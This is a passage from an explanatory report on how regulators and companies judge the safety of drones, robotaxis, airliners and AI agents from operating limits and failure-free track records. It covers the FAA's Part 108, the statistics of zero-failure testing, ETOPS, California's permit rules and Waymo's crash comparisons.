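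The ground risk class before credits is the same whether a person or a computer flies the drone. EASA's guidance allows for drones so automated that the remote pilot cannot intervene. At level II, a drone with novel or complex features may need only a designer's statement with a short written justification and diagrams of how it works. An unproven autopilot can therefore fly over the farmland with little evidence, which is reasonable as long as the drone stays there.

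### What US waivers did and did not prove

The United States began with a simpler limit, requiring that the pilot be able to see the drone. The FAA finalised Part 107, its rule for drones of up to 55 pounds, in 2016, as the law firm Knobbe Martens recounts in *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. Operators could apply for a waiver to go beyond the rule's limits. According to the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers*, applicants must show that they can still fly safely using alternative methods. For flights beyond the pilot's sight, they need another way to do what the pilot would do by eye, above all spot other aircraft.

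The FAA has drawn on waivers for a general rule before. Part 107 originally restricted flying at night, and Drone U's *2019 NPRM for UAS Rules, and What It All Means* reports that the FAA had granted 1,233 night waivers by the end of 2017. In 2019 the FAA proposed to allow night flights generally. The proposal included a review of exemptions and waivers, and the FAA changed the rule in 2021. The waivers showed demand for night flights and gave the agency practical experience with the conditions it had imposed.

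However, the number of waivers doesn't show how safely drones flew under them, because it includes neither flight hours nor failures. Waiver holders had also persuaded the FAA that they could fly safely, so they were probably more careful than the average operator under a general rule. Conditions differed between waivers, so even well-documented flight hours are hard to pool.

The FAA also gathers experience through its BEYOND programme, in which states and tribes test new kinds of drone flight. In July 2022 the energy company Evergy, a partner of the Kansas transport department, received a statewide waiver for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Over three days in 2024, the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma flew drones within sight for 20 hours in total to monitor festival crowds, and it reported no incursions. Twenty hours is enough to test whether the procedures work on a busy weekend, but far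 too short to estimate a risk measured per million hours. The Choctaw Nation next planned to fly at 800 feet with other aircraft temporarily excluded, pairing the step up with a new limit. AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026) reports that the programme's second phase will add up to eight participants.

Under guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, operators in the "specific" category also can't automatically rely on safety data from the many drones in the "open" category, because "specific" flights may take place in riskier surroundings.

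Case-by-case approval also becomes slow once thousands of companies want it. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, complains in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that a patchwork of waivers and exemptions made innovative uses possible but limited how far they could scale.

### Permits and certificates under Part 108

On 7 August 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The Department of Transportation (2025) said the rule was meant to make such flights routine, without waivers or exemptions. Operators would generally stay at or below 400 feet, and the FAA would approve each area where they fly. It would sort these areas into five categories by population density, with tighter restrictions over denser ones. The population data would come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part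 108 NPRM* (2025). Drones could not fly over large open-air gatherings, such as concerts.

Lower-risk operators would need a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly. Under a permit, drones could weigh up to 55 pounds for package delivery and 1,320 pounds for farm work, with further limits on fleet size and on the population density of the area below, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Operators with larger fleets or riskier flights would need a certificate. The FAA would review their plans thoroughly, supervise them more closely, and require a training programme and a formal system for managing safety, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

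Neither route would require a traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would instead test their drones against industry standards that the FAA accepts. The flight coordinators who oversee a certified company's drones and intervene if necessary would not need a pilot's certificate either. The proposal relies on operating limits to make up for these looser requirements.

A good record under a waiver would not guarantee an operator approval under the FAA's proposed Part 108. Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that experts at an industry summit saw a substantial gap between the flights the FAA already approves and those the proposal would permit. But Part 108 would provide better evidence for the next step up, because operators would have to report each drone's flight hours and any loss of control, so the FAA could calculate a failure rate.

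### The dispute over right of way

Under Part 107, drones must give way to all crewed aircraft. The proposed Part 108 would give its drones right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device. This wouldn't apply when the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas.

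More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). Critics argued that rules that vary by area would confuse pilots, and that requiring crewed aircraft to yield was impractical. NAAA, the association of US agricultural pilots, considered the change dangerous for people who fly at low altitude. Its concern is understandable because a pilot spraying crops has little chance of seeing a small drone in time to turn away.

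Many commenters wanted more crewed aircraft to broadcast their positions, and some considered a mandate the only workable way to prevent collisions. Cheap portable devices for broadcasting were a popular idea. A smaller group thought drone companies should bear more of the cost and equip their drones to detect all aircraft, including those that don't broadcast. Others replied that this equipment was too expensive and unproven. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out for crewed flights below 500 feet but decided against proposing it because of the cost.

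In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for 14 days and posed seven questions, mostly about the alternative devices. One concerned the downsides of requiring an indicator that warns the pilot when the device has stopped working. The indicator matters because if a transmitter fails without warning, the pilot still expects the drone to yield, but the drone may have no way to detect the aircraft.

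*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline. The FAA has not published the text, so we don't yet know whether it includes the right-of-way proposal. Ryan also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

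### When the limits fail

Operating limits protect people only if the drone stays inside them. A fault that gives a drone the wrong position can also stop its software boundary from working, and a wrongly set return-to-home point can send it over houses it was meant to avoid. SORA's three-minute assumption is rather lenient, because with half an hour of battery left, the drone in the example could cover 54 kilometres at top speed, ten times the distance its operator had to consider.

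Operators also need to know how many people are under the drone. Population maps often use census data, which record where people live. EASA warns that such maps may show commercial, industrial and recreational areas as unpopulated even though they are crowded for part of the day. An operator who relies on one could fly over a full business park on a weekday morning and treat it as almost empty. At the lower assurance levels, the authority may never check the operator's assessment, because much of the evidence consists of the operator's own declarations.

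Other kinds of harm don't count towards the level. SORA measures deaths among uninvolved people and leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment, so an empty field crossed by a major power line can have a low ground risk class. SORA also doesn't yet cover collisions between two drones, although EASA expects companies with many flights to keep their own drones apart.

The last weakness is that the target limits the risk per flight hour but not the total number of hours flown. A fleet of 1,000 drones, each flying eight hours a day, flies about 2.9 million hours a year. At one death per million hours, it would cause about three deaths a year, even with no increase in the risk per hour. Over farmland, at the level II rate of one loss of control per 100 hours, the operator could lose control of 80 drones a day.

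The fleet-size limits in Part 108 permits would apply to each company, not to the combined number of drones that several companies fly over the same suburb. The FAA could still estimate the total traffic, because each operator would have to state roughly how many flights a day it plans in each area.

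## How much failure-free use proves: the statistics of a track record

Before an operator can go from flying a drone over farmland to flying it over a town, somebody has to show that the drone rarely fails. The obvious evidence is a long run of flights without a failure, and the run usually has to be longer than people expect.

### A record with no failures

Let *p* be the chance of a failure in one unit of exposure, such as a mile, an hour or an action. The chance of getting through one unit without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* units in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An unreliable system seldom manages a long clean run, so a long clean run is evidence against a high failure rate. To claim with confidence *C* that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs a run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would complete it with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

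(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small, gives

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the tester needs about 3/*p* units without a failure. At 99% the figure is 4.6/*p*.

Showing that a drone loses control no more than once in 100 hours, the rate tolerated over farmland, takes 300 hours of flight without a loss of control, or a few weeks' work. Showing the rate tolerated over towns without credits, one in 100,000 hours, would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous flight by one drone. This helps explain why regulators ask for a type certificate instead.

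As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, "95% confidence" means that if the drone's failure rate were above the limit, a failure-free run of this length would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the drone is 95% likely to be safe. A regulator who tested twenty drones that were all slightly too unreliable should expect to pass about one of them.

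The best-known use of the formula is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It starts from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The same test would take 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, because these are more common than deaths.

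### Why "better than people" takes far more

A record of 275 million miles without a death would support the claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers. But a car that is only slightly better would probably not produce that record. By the same arithmetic, a car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of covering the distance without a death, and a car that is 20% safer has a 9% chance. A car ten times safer has a 74% chance. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a reply to the RAND work, points out that a car this good could be shown to be safe fairly quickly, but concedes that the first cars won't be this good.

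For a modest improvement, the tester has to accept that some deaths will occur, count them, and compare the count with the human rate. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*))²

where *H* is the human death rate and *λ* is the car's true rate. The 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring the car better at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that is real. The difference between the two rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the driving.

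If the car is 20% safer than human drivers, demonstrating it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the 100-car fleet. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. Chance alone easily moves a count of 99 up or down by ten, so a shorter test could not reliably distinguish the cars' death rate from that of human drivers. If the car is only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

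The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a benchmark set at the start of a decades-long test would be out of date by the end. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. The fleet's successor, Waymo, has since built up a crash record covering far more miles.

### After the first failure

One failure does not ruin a track record, but it makes the test longer. A system with failure rate *p* gets through *n* units with no more than one failure with a probability of about

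e^(−*np*) × (1 + *np*)

Setting this equal to 5% gives *np* = 4.74, so the exposure needed rises from 3/*p* to 4.74/*p*. The table continues the calculation for cars and for an AI agent that must keep harmful actions below 1 in 10,000.

| Failures during the test | Exposure needed at 95% confidence | Cars, for 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | Agent, for 1 harmful action in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
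| 0 | 3.00/*p* | 275 million miles | 30,000 actions |
| 1 | 4.74/*p* | 435 million miles | 47,400 actions |
| 2 | 6.30/*p* | 578 million miles | 63,000 actions |
| 3 | 7.75/*p* | 711 million miles | 77,500 actions |

The tester should choose a row before starting. Someone who plans for 30,000 actions, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,400 gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass this two-part test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and more extensions would raise that figure further.

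A company with 1,000 users, each of whom has the agent take 30 actions a day, would reach 30,000 actions in a day. But at that volume, a limit of 1 in 10,000 still allows three harmful actions every day. To show that the agent harms someone less than once a year, the company would need three years of use at the same volume without a harmful action, or about 33 million actions.

### What the formula takes for granted

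The derivation multiplies the chance of a clean unit by itself *n* times, which is correct only if one unit's outcome doesn't affect the next. Software that checks several times a second whether a self-driving car should brake makes hundreds of decisions during a minute behind the same lorry, but faces roughly one situation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study monitors of this kind and consider independence approximate at best. If an agent's 30,000 actions came from 300 similar jobs, and a job tends to go wrong as a whole, the record is closer to 300 trials and would support a limit of one bad job in 100. Spreading the jobs over many copies of the same agent doesn't necessarily help, because the copies may share weaknesses.

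The system also has to stay the same for its track record to count, so strictly, every update resets the record to zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault may be. In some large programs, engineers eventually reached a point where the next repair was as likely to do harm as good. Still, starting from zero after each small change would be harsh. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant failure rate can be a reasonable first approximation if a simple, separate safety system prevents most accidents whatever happens to the rest of the software.

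Test conditions must also match the conditions of use. A million miles without a failure on dry suburban streets are weak evidence about driving in a snowy city. Engineers can test a bridge with a heavier load than traffic will ever put on it, and then trust it with lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini saw no equivalent for software, which fails on unusual combinations of inputs rather than under excessive load. They knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into a figure for another.

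Finally, somebody has to notice every failure. If people notice only half, the tester needs twice the exposure, and usually nobody knows what share they notice. Cancers that the imaginary scan software missed would be found months later, if at all. In a test car with a safety driver, many failures never become crashes because the driver steps in, so an analyst has to work out what would otherwise have happened. Automatic braking raises the same problem, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary.

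The log also needs to record the type of each error. Salako and Muhammad compared records that note only that an error occurred with records that also show whether the system braked needlessly or failed to brake. An assessor using the less detailed records could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

For airliners, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

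The zero-failure formula would require three billion hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They show that someone with no prior knowledge of a program, who has watched it run for *t* hours without failing, should give it even odds of running for another *t* hours without failing. A year without failure therefore justifies even odds of another such year, and even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require watching the program run without failure for a billion hours first.

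In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The average wait for the first failure would be 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies, but budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

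Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability had fallen from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 after six bug fixes. Even if that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to find. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures early. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long.

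Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, but experiments found that this helped much less than it would if the versions failed independently. If each version fails once in a million runs, independence would mean that two fail together only about three times in a trillion. In practice, an input that one team's program handles wrongly tends to cause errors in the others too. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that proving the versions almost never fail together would require the same impossible amount of testing.

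Very reliable software may still exist. Bell's telephone switches in the US reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand that a program will be that reliable, so Littlewood and Strigini favour designing systems in which no single program has to be. Guidelines for British nuclear plants did this by never crediting safety software with a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands, which left separate protection to provide any further reliability needed. Testers can check a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 30,000 realistic demands.

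### Ways to manage with less exposure

One remedy is to count minor events, which happen often enough to measure. For self-driving cars, a popular measure is the number of disengagements, when a human driver takes over. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. In later work, they recommend using such forecasts for planning but advise against basing safety decisions on them. Takeovers may fall because the car has improved, but also because its drivers have become more relaxed or its routes easier. A company can also fix the most common causes of takeovers without fixing the rare faults that kill people.

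Simulation can supply far more exposure than road driving. By 2020 Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Simulated miles count only as far as the simulation resembles the road, and its designers may have left out the event that would cause a crash. Running tests faster than real time helps most with programs that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a program that handles one input a day, at a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 16 months instead of a million years. A flight-control program handles ten inputs a second, so it gains nothing at that test speed. Somebody also has to determine whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

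A Bayesian calculation lets the tester count evidence from before the test. It starts with a probability that the system is good enough, called the prior, and updates it as results come in. The risk is that people choose a prior for mathematical convenience and smuggle in assumptions they can't defend. With few or no failures in the data, those assumptions can determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by asking for less. The assessor states only how confident she is, *θ*, that the system meets a strict design goal, *ε*. The method then assumes the worst about everything she has not stated. After *n* clean units, her confidence that the failure rate is below the limit *p* is at least

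*θ*e^(−*nε*) / (*θ*e^(−*nε*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*np*))

Take the agent again, with a limit of 1 harmful action in 10,000 and a design goal of 1 in 100,000.

| Prior confidence that the agent meets the design goal | Clean actions needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

Strong prior evidence cuts the testing required by almost three quarters, while a sceptic needs nearly twice as much as the simple formula suggests. The 90% therefore needs its own justification. One source is the history of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for someone who starts with no opinion: after *m* successes in *m* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2). Reaching 90% this way takes eight comparable systems that all turned out well, and they knew of no convincing way to measure whether software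 systems are comparable. Even a strong prior doesn't let a short test establish the most demanding claims. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million, someone has to believe it more or less from the start.

The remaining remedy is gradual release. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which developers need to know how safe a car is to justify large-scale deployment, but can settle that only by deploying at large scale. A small release exposes few people while the evidence is limited. Under the even-odds rule, a fleet with a million clean miles has a 91% chance of adding another 100,000 without a failure, so a cautious developer might expand by a tenth at a time.

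Under that rule, the chance of getting from one million failure-free miles to a billion without a failure is still 1 in 1,000 however many stages the developer uses, because smaller steps don't make the cars any safer. Gradual release protects people only if the developer detects the failure and is willing to stop.

### How twin-engined airliners won permission to cross oceans

From 1953, US rules kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their speed on one engine, so that they could reach it if the other failed. Airlines wanted more direct ocean routes, and jet engines had become much more reliable. The FAA relaxed the limit in steps, to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007).

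The agency tied these steps to how often engines shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months across all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. Under the usual route to approval, that fleet must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours. The shutdown limits in the table are from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, and the standard requirements for airlines are from the FAA.

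| Maximum time from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, at most | What the airline needs |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 0.05 | No minimum experience |
| 120 minutes | 0.05, with a plan to reach 0.02 | 12 months with this aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months of flying at 120 minutes |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | Approval that is mostly limited to one region |

The minimum record gives only a rough estimate of the true shutdown rate. Five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours give a rate of exactly 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.042. To make up for this, the FAA requires manufacturers to investigate the causes of shutdowns and correct them where they can, and it keeps monitoring the rate after approval. Estimates for a single airline are even less certain. An airline with ten of these aircraft might fly 73,000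 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown would put its rate at 0.014, above the strictest limit, for the next twelve months. The FAA treats a high rate at one airline as a reason to investigate, but does not revoke approval on that basis alone.

A single engine shutdown is a minor event because the aircraft normally lands on its other engine. Defense Daily calculated that at a shutdown rate of 0.01, one happens about once in 6,200 eight-hour flights. Losing both engines would be a disaster. At a rate of 0.02, with a three-hour diversion and independent failures, it would happen about once in 50 million flights. Airlines would need 140 years to fly that many at the 2004 level of roughly 1,000 ETOPS flights a day.

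But the two engines share a fuel supply, a crew and often a maintenance team. In August 2001 a twin-engined airliner landed in the Azores with no engine power, after a fuel leak that its crew had not recognised. Nobody could have predicted this from the number of single-engine shutdowns. The FAA called the safe landing extremely lucky, and its 2007 rule required new designs to warn the crew while there is still enough fuel to divert.

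ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Meanwhile the shutdown rate, the programme's own measure, fell to 0.01 or lower, half of what the FAA had once thought was the best the industry could achieve. The agency gives much of the credit to the ETOPS design and maintenance requirements, though engines would presumably have improved somewhat without them.

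Time in service later became optional. Starting with the Boeing 777, a manufacturer could win approval for a new aircraft by testing it hard and showing that it had eliminated the faults of earlier models. Most later airline approvals also did not require the airline to build up experience with the particular aircraft and engine, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). Substituting prior evidence for a track record is better justified for jet engines than for software, because manufacturers can run an engine hard on a test stand, take it apart and look for wear.

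## Driving: from a safety driver to an empty seat

California requires a new permit when a developer takes the employee out of a robotaxi's driver's seat, even though the car's SAE level stays the same. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which covers selling the cars or charging for rides. Companies must complete these phases in order, according to the DMV's 28 April announcement of the current rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

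### Three permits

Before a company tests on public roads, it has to try its cars under controlled conditions similar to those they are meant to operate in. It also needs insurance or other funds to cover $5 million in damages. In the first phase, a trained test driver sits behind the wheel, watches both the road and the system, and must be able to take over immediately. Members of the public may ride along, but the company can't charge them.

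To apply for driverless testing, the company must drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode on public roads, spread throughout its operating limits. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the requirement at 500,000 miles for heavy goods vehicles, of which up to 400,000 may come from other states. The company must then drive the same distance with the driver's seat empty before it can apply to deploy. The law firm Covington calculates a total of at least 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and a million for a heavy one. A level 3 car always needs somebody in the driver's seat, so it skips the driverless phase.

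The driverless application must also include data on the past year's crashes, hard braking and system failures. The company must monitor each car over a communications link with a backup network. For light vehicles, its remote staff must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and if officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

The new rules no longer require companies to report disengagements. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. The industry had pushed for this change. The new measure should be more informative, but it depends more on each company's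 judgement of which takeovers involved a failure.

### What 50,000 miles can show

Under the zero-failure formula, 50,000 miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once per 16,700 miles. The rule doesn't guarantee even that, because it sets a minimum distance but doesn't require the miles to be crash-free. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets where it operates are in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles and a serious-injury crash about once every 4.8 million. A 50,000-mile test is far too short to detect even a large difference from those rates.

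| How often the car crashes | Chance of 50,000 miles with no injury crash | Chance of 50,000 miles with no serious-injury crash |
|---|---|---|
| As often as human drivers | 83% | 99% |
| 5 times as often | 39% | 95% |
| 10 times as often | 15% | 90% |

A car would need to drive about 795,000 miles without an injury crash, sixteen times the minimum, to show that it causes such crashes no more often than people do. The 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles give a tighter limit on the crash rate, one per 167,000 miles, but a crash with a loaded lorry is also likely to do more damage.

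The miles with a test driver are even weaker evidence, because the driver may have prevented crashes. They are also quick to collect. Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish the 50,000 miles in 25 days.

But 50,000 miles will reliably expose faults that happen often. If a car gets stuck behind double-parked vans once every 5,000 miles, its developer should see this about ten times. Requiring the car to cover all of its operating limits helps for the same reason, since a car that can't handle a common type of local junction will probably fail there early on. The mileage requirement is a reasonable check that a car can cope with the city at all, but evidence that it rarely hurts anyone has to come from the safety case.

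### Fourteen subjects for a safety case

Under the DMV's rules, a company must show in its safety case that its engineering has kept the system from posing an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The company must cover 14 subjects or justify any it leaves out. Four of them apply only once the company wants to operate the system without a test driver or deploy it.

| Area | Subjects |
|---|---|
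| The vehicle and its use | Intended use; operating limits*; system design; integration of the system into the vehicle |
| Testing | Verification and validation |
| People who deal with the car | Displays and controls; remote operations*; emergency services*; misuse by passengers and owners* |
| The company | Safety management; fleet maintenance; incident response; conduct after a crash; cybersecurity |

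For remote assistance, the company has to state the average and maximum delay between the car and the person helping it, and explain how it tested that the service works despite these delays. For safety management, it has to give examples of incidents it detected and what it did about them. The section on testing may explain how the company looks for dangerous situations it hasn't yet identified, which are unlikely to occur in 50,000 ordinary miles.

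This is a big change from the federal approach. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has for years encouraged companies to publish safety assessments but does not require them. Covington notes that companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products.

The California requirement still has two weaknesses. First, companies describe the safety case and how the evidence supports it, but the DMV doesn't ask for all the evidence, which it considers potentially "highly technical and voluminous". It can have outside experts review the description but doesn't have to. Second, to grant approval under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department must be satisfied by the testing that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the rules never define that term, which gives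 the DMV a lot of discretion.

The DMV argues that no single overarching safety standard exists for these systems, so each company should state which standards and methods it used. A new company with 50,000 miles of driving could not show that it met any worthwhile numerical limit on serious injuries, even though such a limit would look stricter. The regulator therefore has to judge the quality of the company's reasoning, and seeing more of the evidence would help.

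### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo makes this decision internally. The company reviews each new release against twelve criteria. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, it uses the same process for safety-relevant software updates, new cities and new vehicle models.

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | What they test |
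|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Whether engineers have found the hazards and possible attacks, and whether each requirement has passed its test |
| Crashes | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; high-severity assessment; interactions with vulnerable road users | How often the car is likely to crash, how badly, and how it behaves around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
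| Conduct in traffic | Rules of the road; impeded progress | Whether the car obeys traffic law and avoids blocking other people |
| Handling of problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Whether the company grades, fixes and keeps watching for faults |

In the collision avoidance tests, Waymo puts the software in conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car running a red light. It compares the software's performance with that of a modeled human driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. This standard is demanding because real drivers are often looking elsewhere. However, Waymo grades scenarios in groups, so the software can do worse than the model in some scenarios and still pass.

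Predicted collision risk is an estimate of crashes per million miles at each level of severity. Crashes are too rare to count for a new release, so Waymo also uses near misses from testing and earlier operations, and simulates how they could have ended. It then compares the estimate with the crash rate of human drivers. If the simulation is accurate, this partly solves the problem of test drivers hiding failures by stepping in.

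The high-severity assessment covers situations in which people could be badly hurt. Waymo lists the ones it can reasonably foresee, tests the software in them, and tracks how often it discovers new ones. If new situations keep turning up, the list is probably far from complete. The rate of discovery gives the company some idea of how many situations it has missed, but not which ones.

The criteria for handling problems mostly assess the company's own work. Engineers grade a software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, even if it caused none when they found it. Any risk still above "very low" after they try to reduce it is escalated and given a deadline. Field safety covers monitoring after launch and the ability to suspend the service.

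Three groups take part in approving a release. Each method's owner proposes its target and later reports how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision. It also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, so nobody should be able to lower a target after a disappointing result.

The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It might exclude driving in dense fog, start with part of the fleet, or allow more miles in a city that Waymo understands well than in a new one. It also caps total miles, a kind of limit that the European drone rules lack, though the board can lift the cap whenever it chooses.

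The board weighs the twelve results together without a formula, because Favarò and colleagues think such different risks can't yet be added up into one number. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases. This approach seems realistic, but it leaves outsiders unable to predict when the board would refuse a release. Favarò and colleagues also give no numerical targets, saying that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. The team that writes Waymo's safety case is separate from the people who run the tests, but everyone in the process works for Waymo, including the paper's nine authors.

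### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. Its published figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 183 injury crashes where they would have had about 1,024.

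The first result rests on only three crashes, so chance could have shifted it noticeably. Allowing for that, the reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%, if the human figure is right.

NHTSA requires companies to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, and Waymo counts all of its own reported crashes, regardless of fault. The human figure is much harder to calculate. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excludes freeway crashes, and makes two adjustments.

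Comparisons with human drivers need to adjust for location because robotaxis spend much of their time in busy areas, where everyone crashes more. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi company that does 70% of its driving in the centre should compare its rate with 4.8, the average human drivers would have if they split their driving the same way. If its cars have 2.4 injury crashes per million miles, their rate is 14% below the city average and 50% below the adjusted one.

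The other adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to include them. This favors Waymo but doesn't explain the result, since the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without the correction, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

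Critics can also easily make Waymo look worse than it is by comparing its figure, which counts crashed Waymo vehicles per mile, with the number of human crashes per mile. A typical police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so this comparison would make human drivers seem nearly twice as safe as they are.

The human rate matters even more in the results for each city.

| Area | Waymo's miles without a driver | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
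|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |

Waymo's crash rate is similar in Atlanta and Los Angeles, but the human rate is more than twice as high in Atlanta. Most of the variation in the last column therefore comes from the human drivers, or from how Waymo estimates their crash rate.

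Waymo's reduction in injury crashes also varied by crash type. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These figures count crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

### What the crash data leave out

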